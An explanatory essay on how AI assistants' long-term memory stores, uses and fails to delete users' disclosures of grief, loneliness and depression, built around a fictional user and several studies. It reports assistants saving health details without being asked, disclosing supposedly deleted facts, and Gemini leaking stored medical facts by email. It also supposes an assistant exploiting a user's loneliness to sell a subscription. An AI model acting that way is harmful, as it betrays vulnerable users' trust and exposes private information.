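# What an AI assistant should remember about a user's grief, loneliness or mental illness

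## How an assistant comes to remember a user's distress

Many AI assistants now have long-term memory, meaning that they carry information from one conversation into later ones. This saves users from repeating themselves. Companies advertise the feature with examples such as meeting notes, diets and travel plans, but people also tell assistants that a parent has died, that they have no friends left or that they have bipolar disorder. A vulnerability disclosure is any statement that reveals that the user is grieving, lonely, mentally ill or otherwise in distress. There are open questions about whether such disclosures should enter long-term memory and, if they do, what a company may do with them. The answers depend partly on how the memory works.

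Mara, a fictional user, tells her assistant in March that her husband has died. In May she mentions that she speaks to nobody, and in June she writes that a doctor has diagnosed her with depression.

### From a message to a memory

A conversation does not change the language model inside an assistant, so nothing from it stays in the model afterwards. The model computes each reply from the text it is given, called the context. To remember something, the system has to store text outside the model and insert it into the context of a later conversation.

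After Mara's message in March, the software may or may not write a note. In ChatGPT's original design, the model did this during the chat by calling a program named "bio" and passing it a sentence to save. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the process from the chat histories of 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested their own data under EU law and donated it. The researchers found 2,050 notes and traced each one to the message that preceded it. Only 84 of those messages, about 4%, contained a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". The model wrote the other 96% without an explicit request, although the keyword search will have missed some requests worded differently, probably too few to change the overall finding. One note recorded that a user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". The model was still selective, since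 roughly one message in eleven led to a note in conversations that produced any.

Next the system stores what it has written, in a form that varies by design. A saved memory is a single stored note about a user. A memory summary is a running description of the user that the system rewrites as new conversations come in. Claude currently keeps separate notes under topic headings and writes them during the chat, according to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT has moved towards the summary. Saved memories might hold Mara's three disclosures as three sentences, which she can read and delete one at a time. A summary might merge them into something like "recently widowed, lives alone, has had depression since her loss", even though she never said that she lived alone or that the death caused her depression.

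When Mara opens a new chat in September, the system has to bring stored text back into the context. It can insert everything, as Anthropic's older design did with its summary at the start of each new standalone conversation, or it can select. Google says Gemini analyses the request and determines whether past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Some assistants also search past chats directly for passages that match the request and add them to the context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. With search, Mara's remark in May could reach a reply in September even if the system never wrote a note about it.

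The model then writes its reply using the request and whatever the system has inserted. Sometimes the effect is obvious, as when a reply opens with condolences. Memory can also lead to a gentler tone, a different recommendation or a more specific web search, and Mara might not realise that memory was the cause. ChatGPT can list the sources of personal context beneath a reply, but OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, warns that the list may not show every factor.

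### From notes to a rewritten profile

The design of ChatGPT's memory has changed quickly. OpenAI began testing the feature in February 2024 and launched it that April. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* reported that Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at the company, likened the first version to a notebook. Users could open the list of notes and delete any of them. OpenAI has since described these notes as depending on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, but this understates how much the early system saved without instructions. In the original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI already invited users to let ChatGPT pick up details by itself, and the count by Dash and colleagues suggests that it did so most of the time.

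In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on past conversations as well as the list of saved memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process, which the company calls "dreaming", reads across a user's chat history and curates memories from it. At first dreaming supplemented the saved memories. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that on 4 June 2026 OpenAI began to release a rebuilt version, which writes a memory summary that the user can read and correct. The summary is a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. Some users can still switch back to the older list.

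OpenAI changed the system mainly because notes become outdated. It gives the example of a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, which the new system rewrites in the past tense after the trip. On OpenAI's own tests, correct factual recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The score for keeping notes current as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in the last of those years.

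These gains do not fully apply to Mara's case. Unlike a trip, grief has no end date on which "is grieving" should become "was grieving". OpenAI also measures only recall, adherence to preferences, and whether memories are up to date. It counts holding back as a success only when the user has asked for it, as in one of its listed preferences, "don't bring up Stan again". A system could score well on all three measures and still mention a user's dead husband in a reply about train times.

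### What a deletion leaves behind

Suppose Mara regrets mentioning her diagnosis and wants it gone. By then, the information may exist in several places, each with its own control. Either the chat log (the stored text of past conversations) or the memories made from it can remain after the other is gone. The model itself may also contain the information if the company has used her conversations for training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it performs better for everyone.

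| Where the information sits | What it consists of | What can remain after the user deletes it or switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | One note about the user | The conversation behind the note and, at OpenAI, a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
| Memory summary | A description that the system keeps rewriting | The past chats, from which the system can build new memories if the user turns memory back on |
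| Search over past chats | No separate record; the system reads the chat log on demand | The chat log and any saved memories |
| Chat log | The full text of past conversations | Saved memories that the system made from those conversations |
| Trained model | Internal numbers adjusted on many users' text | Whatever the model has already learned from the text |

Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, because they are stored separately. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a fact from ChatGPT entirely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then clear it from the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. For Mara, that could mean finding an email from her doctor in a linked account. This separation is a design choice. Under Claude's older memory design, deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary, normally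 within 24 hours, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's help page. Under the current design, the notes stay until the user deletes them individually.

Information is hardest to erase once a model has been trained on it. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. The UK's data protection regulator has acknowledged in draft guidance that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it (quoted in Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, *FORGETMENOT*, 2026).

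Their experiment suggests that even the ordinary controls are imperfect. The three researchers gave invented personal histories to five assistants (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika), deleted the chats and memories as far as each product allowed, waited 48 hours and then asked about the facts. All five still disclosed some of them, in about 2% of answers for Claude and 18% for ChatGPT. The wait was short, given that OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days to delete information derived from past chats, so some of the remaining data may have been awaiting deletion, but a user could still encounter a painful detail days after deleting it.

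### Stated facts, inferred facts and two kinds of rule

Mara said that she has depression. If she had only asked about the side effects of an antidepressant, a system might have inferred and recorded the same diagnosis, possibly wrongly, since people also ask such questions for relatives. Dash and colleagues had a language model compare each ChatGPT note with what the user had written. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. The 9% probably overstates the errors, because some users had uploaded files that the rating model could not see. But some of the weakly supported notes clearly went beyond what the user had written. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and the note read "User likes Nirvana."

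When an assistant infers an illness, it creates a health record that the user never supplied and may not think to look for, whereas a similar inference about a band is harmless. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a user can spot and delete a wrong fact in seconds, but that a wrong assumption is much harder to see. The summary page is only a partial remedy, since OpenAI acknowledges that it may omit details.

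Two kinds of rule can govern an assistant's memory of a user's distress, and the two are often confused in public discussion. A storage rule determines what may enter memory and how long it stays. Anthropic applies one by having Claude leave health information out of its memory by default. A use rule determines when and for what purpose a stored fact may influence a reply or another decision. The "Don't mention this again" button in ChatGPT's memory summary works as a use rule because, according to OpenAI, it reduces future references to the information but does not delete the source.

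Storage rules and use rules each have a weakness. A storage rule may cover only one of the places where the information is kept. Claude's default keeps Mara's diagnosis out of its notes, but the exceptions Anthropic lists for searching past chats cover things like incognito conversations and linked financial accounts, not health. Under a use rule, the company still holds the fact, and Mara has to trust the system to apply the rule every time. The rule may also have exceptions. ChatGPT, for example, can still make limited use of earlier context in rare, high-risk situations even when its memory is turned off.

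### Leverage and other harms

The most serious worry about remembered distress is that someone will exploit it. Leverage is the use of a remembered vulnerability to move the user towards something that serves someone else. Suppose the company behind Mara's assistant earns money when she renews a subscription, and the assistant uses her remark in May to recommend the service for companionship in the evenings. That is leverage even if everything the assistant says is true and no employee planned it. Persuading Mara to chat for another hour would also be leverage if the reply appealed to her loneliness and the extra hour benefited the company.

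Memory can also cause other problems, which call for different remedies. In a breach, the harm comes from information reaching someone who should not have it, rather than from anyone steering the user. When Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini the ability to send email, it disclosed stored facts about their invented users to outside recipients in 31.9% of tests. These facts included a medical procedure after a miscarriage.

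Users can be embarrassed or hurt even when no one else is present. The Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on its memories and received one with a wedding ring, although the marriage had ended. The same article describes how Facebook showed the blogger Eric Meyer an automatic "Year in Review" video with smiling pictures of his daughter, who had recently died of cancer. Facebook's software had not detected Meyer's grief, so it was not exploiting it.

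Bad advice is a separate risk, and it can come from an outdated memory. In OpenAI's example, a user who has returned home asks for a takeaway and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. Mara's equivalent would be a note about depression that affects replies long after she has recovered. Encryption guards against breaches, and more up-to-date summaries guard against outdated advice, but neither does much to stop the company from using accurate information that Mara gave it as leverage.

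Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is an influential way to analyse such cases. It holds that privacy is respected when information flows as the norms of its original setting allow, rather than when it stays hidden. The theory describes a flow by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information and transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes, such as confidentiality or consent). When Mara tells her doctor about her depression, she is both sender and subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information is a diagnosis and the transmission principle is medical confidentiality. If the doctor passes the diagnosis to her landlord, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the recipient is different and the diagnosis is no longer confidential. The theory is harder to apply to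 an assistant because people use the same one for letters, shopping and confessions, so it is unclear which setting's norms Mara would be relying on if she told it about her depression.

### Four requests in September

In September Mara makes four requests, each in a new conversation. In the first three she does not refer to anything she disclosed between March and June.

A widow with depression asks an assistant to write a letter to her landlord. Her husband's death may be relevant if his name is on the lease, but her depression probably is not, and whatever the assistant writes will reach a third party.

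Suppose an assistant remembers that a user is lonely, and she asks whether to renew a costly subscription she used to share with her husband. The assistant could exploit her loneliness to persuade her to renew, especially if the seller is the assistant's own company or one that pays it. The same memory could also protect her by leading the assistant to ask whether she still uses the subscription.

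When a user asks about sleeping tablets, it is usually a routine request for information. If she is recently bereaved, isolated and depressed, the question may still be routine, or it may be a sign of danger. The assistant can distinguish her from other users only if it has retained something from earlier conversations.

Finally, Mara asks for a plan for the anniversary of the death. This time she raises the loss herself, but the assistant must still decide how to use the other two disclosures: whether to suggest inviting people, when she has said that she speaks to nobody, and whether to allow for her depression. Another question is what the assistant should have done if she had not asked. Bringing up or acting on a remembered fact when the user has not raised it is called proactive use, and a message about the anniversary could be a kindness or a shock.

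People hold roughly four views on such requests. Some think an assistant should keep disclosures of vulnerability out of long-term memory unless the user asks it to remember them. Others want it to remember them to care for the user, by responding tactfully and noticing when something is wrong. A third group would treat the disclosures like clinical records, with duties of confidentiality and limits on who may see them and why. A fourth group thinks no general rule about storage is adequate and would judge each use by whether it fits the context in which the user spoke.

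## The view that such disclosures should be left out unless the user asks

Supporters of exclusion by default would let an assistant use Mara's disclosures in the conversation where she makes them, but would keep her loss, loneliness and depression out of long-term memory unless she asks the assistant to remember them. Their position rests on data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should hold only the personal information it needs for a definite purpose. When Mara wrote in March, she needed a kind reply and perhaps some help with the funeral, and the assistant could provide both without saving anything permanently. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What should AI forget?* that information is not worth keeping just because it is useful in the moment.

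### The case for leaving them out

A company cannot leak, hand over to a court, misread or exploit a fact that it does not hold. Other safeguards depend on what the model or the company does later. A rule about how memories may be used works only if the model follows it every time, and a promise not to use them for advertising lasts only as long as the company's policy. Leaving a disclosure out also spares Mara from having to predict how it might be used. In June she can't know which apps she will connect to the assistant next year, or what its maker will be selling by then. Xu and colleagues point out that connected accounts and tools create new ways for information to leave memory, so neither users nor researchers can easily foresee where a disclosure will end up.

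This argument is incomplete, because the diagnosis would remain in Mara's chat log, where an intruder could find it or a court could order its release. Exclusion removes one copy, although it may be the most convenient one. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, observes that a chat history is full of recipes, code and half-finished questions, whereas saved memories are short and the system can insert them into later conversations. The memories would be more useful than the log to anyone trying to find Mara's weak points quickly, and to software that chooses adverts.

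People also confide in an assistant without picturing the company behind it. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, explain this with findings from the psychology of relationships. Fluent conversation encourages people to treat an assistant as a companion, and with repeated use they develop rapport and disclose more. Unlike a friend, the system can store and analyse what they tell it indefinitely, and the company that runs it may also have access. The paper's term for this is "AI information processing with a human face".

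They distinguish weak access, in which a system acquires someone's information, from strong access, in which somebody perceives or understands it. Mara may feel safe telling a machine about her depression because no person is listening. But weak access can become strong access when an employee reads the log. Weak access can also harm her even if no person reads the log, such as when an algorithm uses the information to refuse her a mortgage.

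If Register and colleagues are right, Mara was hardly thinking about a stored profile in March, so we can infer little about what she wants from her silence about memory. They add that people who find their privacy hard to manage often tire of trying and become less careful, which is a reason not to make exclusion depend on the user's vigilance. But the evidence is mixed. Much of it comes from earlier studies of companion apps and social robots, and some of those studies found that people disclosed less when a humanlike machine made them uncomfortable. Register and colleagues call their predictions tentative.

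A stored note can also turn a passing state into a lasting label. Mara's remark that she speaks to nobody described her life in May, but a note reading "User is socially isolated" has no end date and could still affect replies after she has joined a choir. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found ChatGPT notes of this kind, including one that recorded a temporary complaint as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They give examples but don't count how often this happens, and they altered the details to protect the users. In the audit by Dash and colleagues, 73% of the notes with psychological content recorded desires and 14% recorded emotions, which suggests that ChatGPT kept little about feelings and mostly saved goals and preferences that were likely to last.

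### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI adopted a version of this rule in February 2024, when it announced ChatGPT's memory and said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found a similar statement in the company's memory FAQ on 23 January 2026, but it was gone by October. OpenAI now warns there that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and it recommends a temporary chat, started without personalisation, for anything the user wants to keep out.

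The older promise still appears in OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about an annual recap. The page, which the company revised around August 2026, describes ChatGPT as trained not to remember health details proactively unless the user explicitly asks. Both statements could be true, because training a model to avoid something makes it rarer without ruling it out. But Mara would expect different things depending on whether she read this page, which implies that she would normally have to ask ChatGPT to remember her diagnosis, or the other one, which implies that sharing it can be enough.

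Anthropic has turned exclusion into a setting. Since August 2026 Claude has by default left out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas". The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, a notice in the chat offers to switch the setting on. In Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, the company presents the opt-in as a convenience for people who are tired of re-explaining such topics. Its example is a gluten allergy that Claude takes into account when planning meals. (Google's closest equivalent for Gemini concerns proactive assumptions about sensitive matters, so it works more like a use rule.)

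Once the setting is on, Claude starts saving sensitive topics and shows a notice each time so that the user can review the new note. Claude does not save these topics on older versions of the mobile app, which can't display the notice. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Anthropic says Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

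This design follows the exclusion view closely, but it leaves doubt about two of Mara's three disclosures. Depression is plainly a health matter, but Anthropic's list names neither grief nor loneliness. The everyday context that Claude does remember includes "The people and places in your work and life", so a husband's death could be either remembered or excluded. The worst outcome would be for Claude to note in February that Mara was married and then treat the death in March as too sensitive to record. It would keep the outdated fact without the correction, and it might later suggest a restaurant for her wedding anniversary. Anthropic's help page does not cover this case.

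### Whether ChatGPT kept to the rule

Dash and colleagues tested OpenAI's promise on real accounts, using chat histories donated by 80 regular users. They recruited the users through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Sixty-five had at least one saved memory.

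The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label all 2,050 notes using the definitions in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It labeled 28% as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, which EU law protects more strictly. Health appeared in 61% of the special-category notes, or nearly 90 notes. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, and 54% had some type of special-category data.

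Some users had special-category data stored in memory without asking for it, unless the labels or the search for requests were badly wrong. At least 35 participants had such data in memory, but only 25 ever made an explicit request of any kind. ChatGPT wrote 96% of all notes without an explicit request, though Dash and colleagues do not give a separate figure for sensitive ones.

Some of the labels may be wrong. Two of the authors checked 100 English notes by hand. They agreed with each other on the legal categories 88% of the time, but with the model only 74% of the time. Special-category notes are rare, so even a modest rate of false positives could account for much of the 7%. The labels for psychological content were more reliable, with the authors and the model agreeing 93% of the time.

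For Mara, the psychological content may matter more than the legal categories. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of the notes described a mental state. They counted ordinary wishes and preferences as mental states, so most of these notes had nothing to do with distress. About 150 recorded an emotion. Some notes contained disclosures that no list of protected data covers, such as one about a user's "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". A filter built on the legal categories would miss this disclosure, because fear of failure is not an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation. It would probably miss loneliness and ordinary grief for the same reason.

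Zaman and Hoque studied a larger and very different group, 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their ChatGPT histories in February 2026. They used an open model, Llama 3.3, to look for health information and found it in 21% of 179,057 conversations and 41% of 7,051 memory records. Of the memory records with health information, 62% held only background such as age, gender or occupation. Only 135 concerned stigmatised conditions, which cover mental and reproductive health, sexually transmitted infections and substance use. The researchers also told the model to treat any symptom or drug as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, which inflates the count when people ask on behalf of relatives.

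Zaman and Hoque labelled conversations and memories in the same way, so their data can be used to compare what people disclosed with what ChatGPT stored. Stigmatised conditions made up 8.1% of the health disclosures in conversations and 4.7% of those in memory. Symptoms fell from 16.0% to 4.3%. The share of records that they rated as a high or extreme privacy risk was 3.6% in both. These figures do not support Zaman and Hoque's conclusion that memory disproportionately retains high-risk diagnoses. The older ChatGPT seems to have been less inclined to store acute health matters. OpenAI's training may have worked to some extent, or the system may have ignored complaints that would soon be out of date.

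Garimella's analysis of 12,112 notes from 766 users gives a better idea of what sensitive information was saved. It has the same number of users as Zaman and Hoque's memory records and apparently uses the same donated data, so it does not independently confirm their results. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the notes. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. A highly sensitive group, which included mental-health crises, addiction and trauma, contained 84 notes from 46 users (0.7% of the notes but 6% of the users). Another 23 notes amounted to medical records. One listed six drugs with their strengths, including antipsychotics and an antidepressant, and another recorded a user's belief that they might have antisocial personality disorder.

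Garimella also found identifying details about other people in 703 notes. A note about a bereavement will usually contain such details, and the relatives it describes have no way of knowing it exists.

Garimella found that users had asked for only 0.6% of the notes, while Zaman and Hoque's keyword search put the figure at 4.6%. The estimate depends on the method, but both results are consistent with Dash and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT wrote the overwhelming majority without being asked.

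All three analyses concern the saved memories of ChatGPT's older design, and the donated histories predate the rebuilt version that OpenAI began to release in June 2026. Repeating the analyses on the new memory summary would be difficult because, to the best of Zaman and Hoque's knowledge, the files users can now export no longer contain the memory entries. Outsiders can still test the system by questioning it. Jarin and colleagues did this with invented users in June and July 2026 and found that current assistants store a wide range of personal details, including health. Their tests came before Claude's new default, so they cannot show how well that filter works.

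### Whether users can exercise the choice

Leaving these disclosures out unless the user asks requires people to make a decision that many do not know enough to make. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed that the assistant remembered things only within a single chat, a belief that gives a person no reason to protect anything. Others thought that their conversations went straight into the model's training. One had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it, and another doubted that pressing delete removed anything from the company's database. Several wanted to decide what went into memory. The participants were young and mostly well educated, so the study identifies kinds of misunderstanding without showing how common they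 are.

Timing is another obstacle. Xu and colleagues asked 146 adults in the United States about occasions when they had wanted an AI to forget something, and collected 179 incidents. They sorted the information into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the usual legal lists and the companies' own policies. The study recruited only people who had wanted an AI to forget something, so it can't show how common that wish is. But it exposes a weakness in temporary and incognito chats, which the user must choose at the start. Mara might have opened a chat in March to ask about a death certificate and ended up writing about her marriage, when it was too late to make the chat temporary.

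According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use even a temporary chat to personalise future replies if the user saves it, because saving converts it into a regular chat.

Xu and colleagues propose a standing rule instead. The user selects categories once, and a program called Fence detects conversations that fall under them and keeps their contents out of long-term memory. The user can make exceptions. Fifteen people did the same tasks with Fence and with ordinary after-the-fact deletion. They said Fence was easier to use and more trustworthy, and they better understood what the system would remember. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own design on a small group who had already wanted an AI to forget something. Fence also blocks whole conversations, so if Mara mentioned her husband's death while working out the terms of her lease, she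 would lose the notes on the lease too.

When users later change their minds about a disclosure, an assistant may stop mentioning it without erasing it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a memory that tracked which exchange each stored entry came from, so that a deletion request could exclude exactly the entries from that exchange. The model then disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when Ramesh only instructed it to forget. Yet an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange, since the exchange may already have influenced the remaining entries.

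Commercial assistants mostly store text rather than the internal values Ramesh worked with, but a summary that the system keeps rewriting could have a similar problem. If the system had written that Mara "prefers gentle reminders" because of her diagnosis, removing the word "depression" would leave that phrase behind.

Mara also has to find a note before she can delete it. OpenAI says the memory summary leaves out some details because they matter less, come from a source that the page does not list separately, or are "unsuitable for the summary". The company does not define "unsuitable", but a painful detail is a likely candidate, so the summary may omit the note she is looking for. Jarin and colleagues found that, on average, the memory users could see in the assistants they tested revealed about 20% less than the assistants had stored. Asking the assistant is not a reliable check either,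 because indirect prompts brought out some health details that direct questions did not. Some of the facts that surfaced after deletion were about self-harm.

A notice at the moment of saving would help. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gives one whenever it creates or updates a saved memory, but when Zaman and Hoque tested this, the notice did not always appear.

Consent is harder still for someone in distress. Claude offers its opt-in the first time it declines to save something sensitive, which for Mara could be the evening in June when she writes about her diagnosis. She would have to weigh open-ended storage against an immediate wish not to go through it all again, and the fatigue that Register and colleagues describe makes a quick yes more likely. This is an inference, since neither Zhang's group nor Xu's set out to study people in acute grief or depression. Claude's notices and its removal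 of saved items make a hasty yes easier to reverse if Mara notices and acts. Asking her again a few weeks later would be a further safeguard. She should still be allowed to decide, because a grieving adult can know what she wants.

### What can be said against exclusion

Some people want the assistant to remember what they confide in it. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study hoped that it would "remember what was confided", and another expected "a sense of closeness" from an assistant that knew its user. The researchers report that the appeal of companionship often outweighed worries about privacy. Exclusion by default can accommodate these users only if they know that they can ask. A lonely user who has to start over every evening may conclude that the assistant cannot remember. Claude's one-time notice addresses this problem, whereas OpenAI's 2024 rule left users to discover the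 option for themselves.

Remembered health information can also lead to better advice. Axios reported the account of Wadsworth Kaplan, an OpenAI executive who asked ChatGPT which vaccinations she needed for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on laboratory results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Because she supplied the results herself, her story is a good argument for letting people opt in, but a weaker one for storing the diagnosis of someone who never thought about the matter.

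The most serious difficulty is that ordinary requests can also reveal distress. Mara might ask for recipes for one, change her emergency contact or query a bill in her husband's name. Each request hints at her loss without mentioning her feelings. A filter strict enough to discard them all would make the assistant much less useful for everyday tasks, but if a looser filter kept them, a model could infer from them that she is a widow. Exclusion by default can therefore reduce what an assistant knows about a user's distress, but the assistant would still need a rule for using whatever remains.

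### What Mara has to explain again

Under this rule, Mara's assistant has no record in September of what happened in the spring. When she asks for help with the letter to her landlord, she has to mention her husband's death if his name is on the lease, which takes one sentence. The assistant can't include her depression in the letter because it doesn't know about it. When she asks about the subscription, the assistant can't exploit her loneliness, but it also can't ask whether she still uses something she used to share. It treats her question about sleeping tablets like anyone else's, unless the company runs a separate safety mechanism, as OpenAI does. If she wants the plan for the anniversary to allow for her isolation and depression, she must describe them again.

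Typing takes little effort, but having to write "my husband has died" to sort out a lease may still be a burden. Anthropic cites this burden as a reason for its opt-in, but neither Anthropic nor the user studies measure it. One advantage of repetition is that Mara can describe herself as she is now. In September she might call herself a widow who is managing fairly well, while a note from March would still describe her as newly bereaved.

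She could avoid most of the repetition by asking the assistant to save one sentence, in her own words, saying that her husband has died and that she does not want to discuss it unless she raises it. That would cover the landlord's letter and leave out the diagnosis. But in Claude, she might first have to turn on a setting that lets it remember every sensitive topic, including her depression the next time she mentions it.

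## The view that an assistant should remember in order to care for the user

Other people would say that making Mara explain repeatedly is a failure of care. A doctor who began every appointment without notes would miss things, and a friend who had to be told about the death each time would be little comfort. On this view, an assistant should give a person who confides in it some of the continuity that a good doctor or friend provides.

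The argument from continuity of care starts with why therapists recall earlier sessions. In *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, Jewell, McAlister and colleagues point out that therapists do this mainly to judge whether a patient is getting better or worse, rather than to keep the conversation familiar. Two people may describe the same moderate stress on the same day but need different responses because one has been improving for weeks and the other declining. Jewell and colleagues cite psychotherapy research in which patients did better, and fewer dropped out, when therapists tracked symptoms from session to session. But those therapists used systematic symptom measures, so the research supports memory in a chatbot only by analogy.

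Supporters also want to spare people the pain of having to explain a loss again, and they argue that memory can help an assistant recognize danger. A question that looks routine may mean something else if the same person wrote about wanting to die a week earlier, and sometimes nobody else could make that connection. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT before she died by suicide. Her case shows that a chat log can contain what no relative or doctor knows. It is weaker evidence that better memory would have saved her, because ChatGPT did recommend 988, the US crisis line, and it is unclear whether she contacted it.

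People who accept the general argument can still disagree about how much an assistant should remember, because noticing danger requires much less memory than giving continuous support. The broad version of the argument calls for a lasting memory designed for support, while the narrow version calls for only a temporary record of serious risk.

### A memory designed for support

In August 2026, Jewell and colleagues set out a detailed form of the broad version in the journal JMIR AI. They object that most mental-health chatbots use memory to make conversations feel personal and to keep people engaged. Such a system could record that Mara often talks about her husband but not whether she sounds more or less desperate than she did a month ago. They propose "therapeutically informed memory", which divides what the system keeps into four types.

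| Type of memory | What it stores | What it might contain about Mara | How it changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Dated events | The death in March and her remark in May that she speaks to nobody | Older and less relevant events count for less |
| Pattern | Thoughts, feelings and behaviour that recur across conversations | A tendency to withdraw when her mood is low, if it keeps recurring | New evidence can strengthen, weaken or retire it |
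| Semantic | Stable background facts | That she is a widow and has a diagnosis of depression | The system checks from time to time that it still holds |
| State-responsive | The user's condition during the current conversation | Exhaustion or hopelessness in what she has just written | It lapses when the session ends unless there is an explicit reason to keep it |

The rules for patterns address the worry that a note will turn a passing state into a label. A pattern starts as a candidate and becomes established only after it recurs in several sessions and has support from more than one source of evidence. What the user confirms about herself counts for more than what the system infers. If Mara joined a choir, her evenings out should weaken a pattern of isolation rather than count as an exception to it. Jewell and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to later research, so a developer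 would still have to decide how many lonely remarks make a pattern.

State-responsive memory takes priority in acute distress. In one example, a woman who cares for an ill parent and tends to withdraw under strain tells the system about a hospitalisation. If she is tired but shows no sign of risk, the system draws on everything it has stored and asks how she is coping with the caring. If she expresses hopelessness or an intent to harm, it suspends that conversation and turns to crisis support, giving the older memories less weight without discarding them. The shift is meant to be gradual, depending on how specific and severe the signals are, and ordinary sadness should not trigger it.

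Jewell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether this arrangement helps people. Their only worked example is Yuna, a mental-health product for workplaces. Three of the six authors work for Yuna, and the other three work for a company that Yuna paid for scientific work. They disclose these ties. They present Yuna as a sign that developers can build such a memory and don't claim that it improves anyone's health.

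They also acknowledge ways it could go wrong. The system might bring up a painful event at a bad moment or detect a pattern that does not exist. It might also mention a real pattern so often that it reinforces the user's negative view of herself. If every conversation touched on Mara's isolation, she could come to see it as part of who she is.

Moving the design to a general assistant would add another difficulty, because Jewell and colleagues wrote it for mental-health tools and want clinicians to keep reviewing what counts as a real pattern or a real sign of risk. No clinician does this when Mara asks a general assistant about her lease. A company that copied the four types of memory without the clinicians would leave out much of what is supposed to make them safe.

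### A temporary record of risk

OpenAI has put the narrow version into practice. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 14 May 2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. If Mara had written in August that she no longer wanted to live, a model that OpenAI trained for safety reasoning could have made a note of it. The company has limited the work to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so grief or loneliness alone should not lead to a note. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

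OpenAI keeps the note "only for a limited time", but does not say how long. ChatGPT may use the note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then try to calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest something safer. OpenAI says the notes are not for general personalisation, so Mara's note should not affect the tone of a letter or the choice of a restaurant.

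Jewell and colleagues' therapeutically informed memory would by default keep Mara's background and let the record of her acute state lapse at the end of the session. OpenAI's safety summaries do almost the opposite, preserving the acute episode and leaving out the background. The contrast is not complete, because Jewell and colleagues also count a moment of acute distress as an event that episodic memory can store. Still, "remembering in order to care" can mean keeping either of two quite different records, and a person could reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

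### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI tested the changes on conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within one long conversation, they improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

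OpenAI did not publish the rates before the change, and without them readers can tell little from the percentages about how safe the model is now. A 39% relative improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to about 28%, or from 70% to about 97%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, if the improvements are relative, ChatGPT previously gave the intended response in at most about 72% of the self-harm tests across conversations and 66% of the tests on harm to others. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limits are 61% and 48%. The company chose difficult cases, so none of these numbers describes ordinary use.

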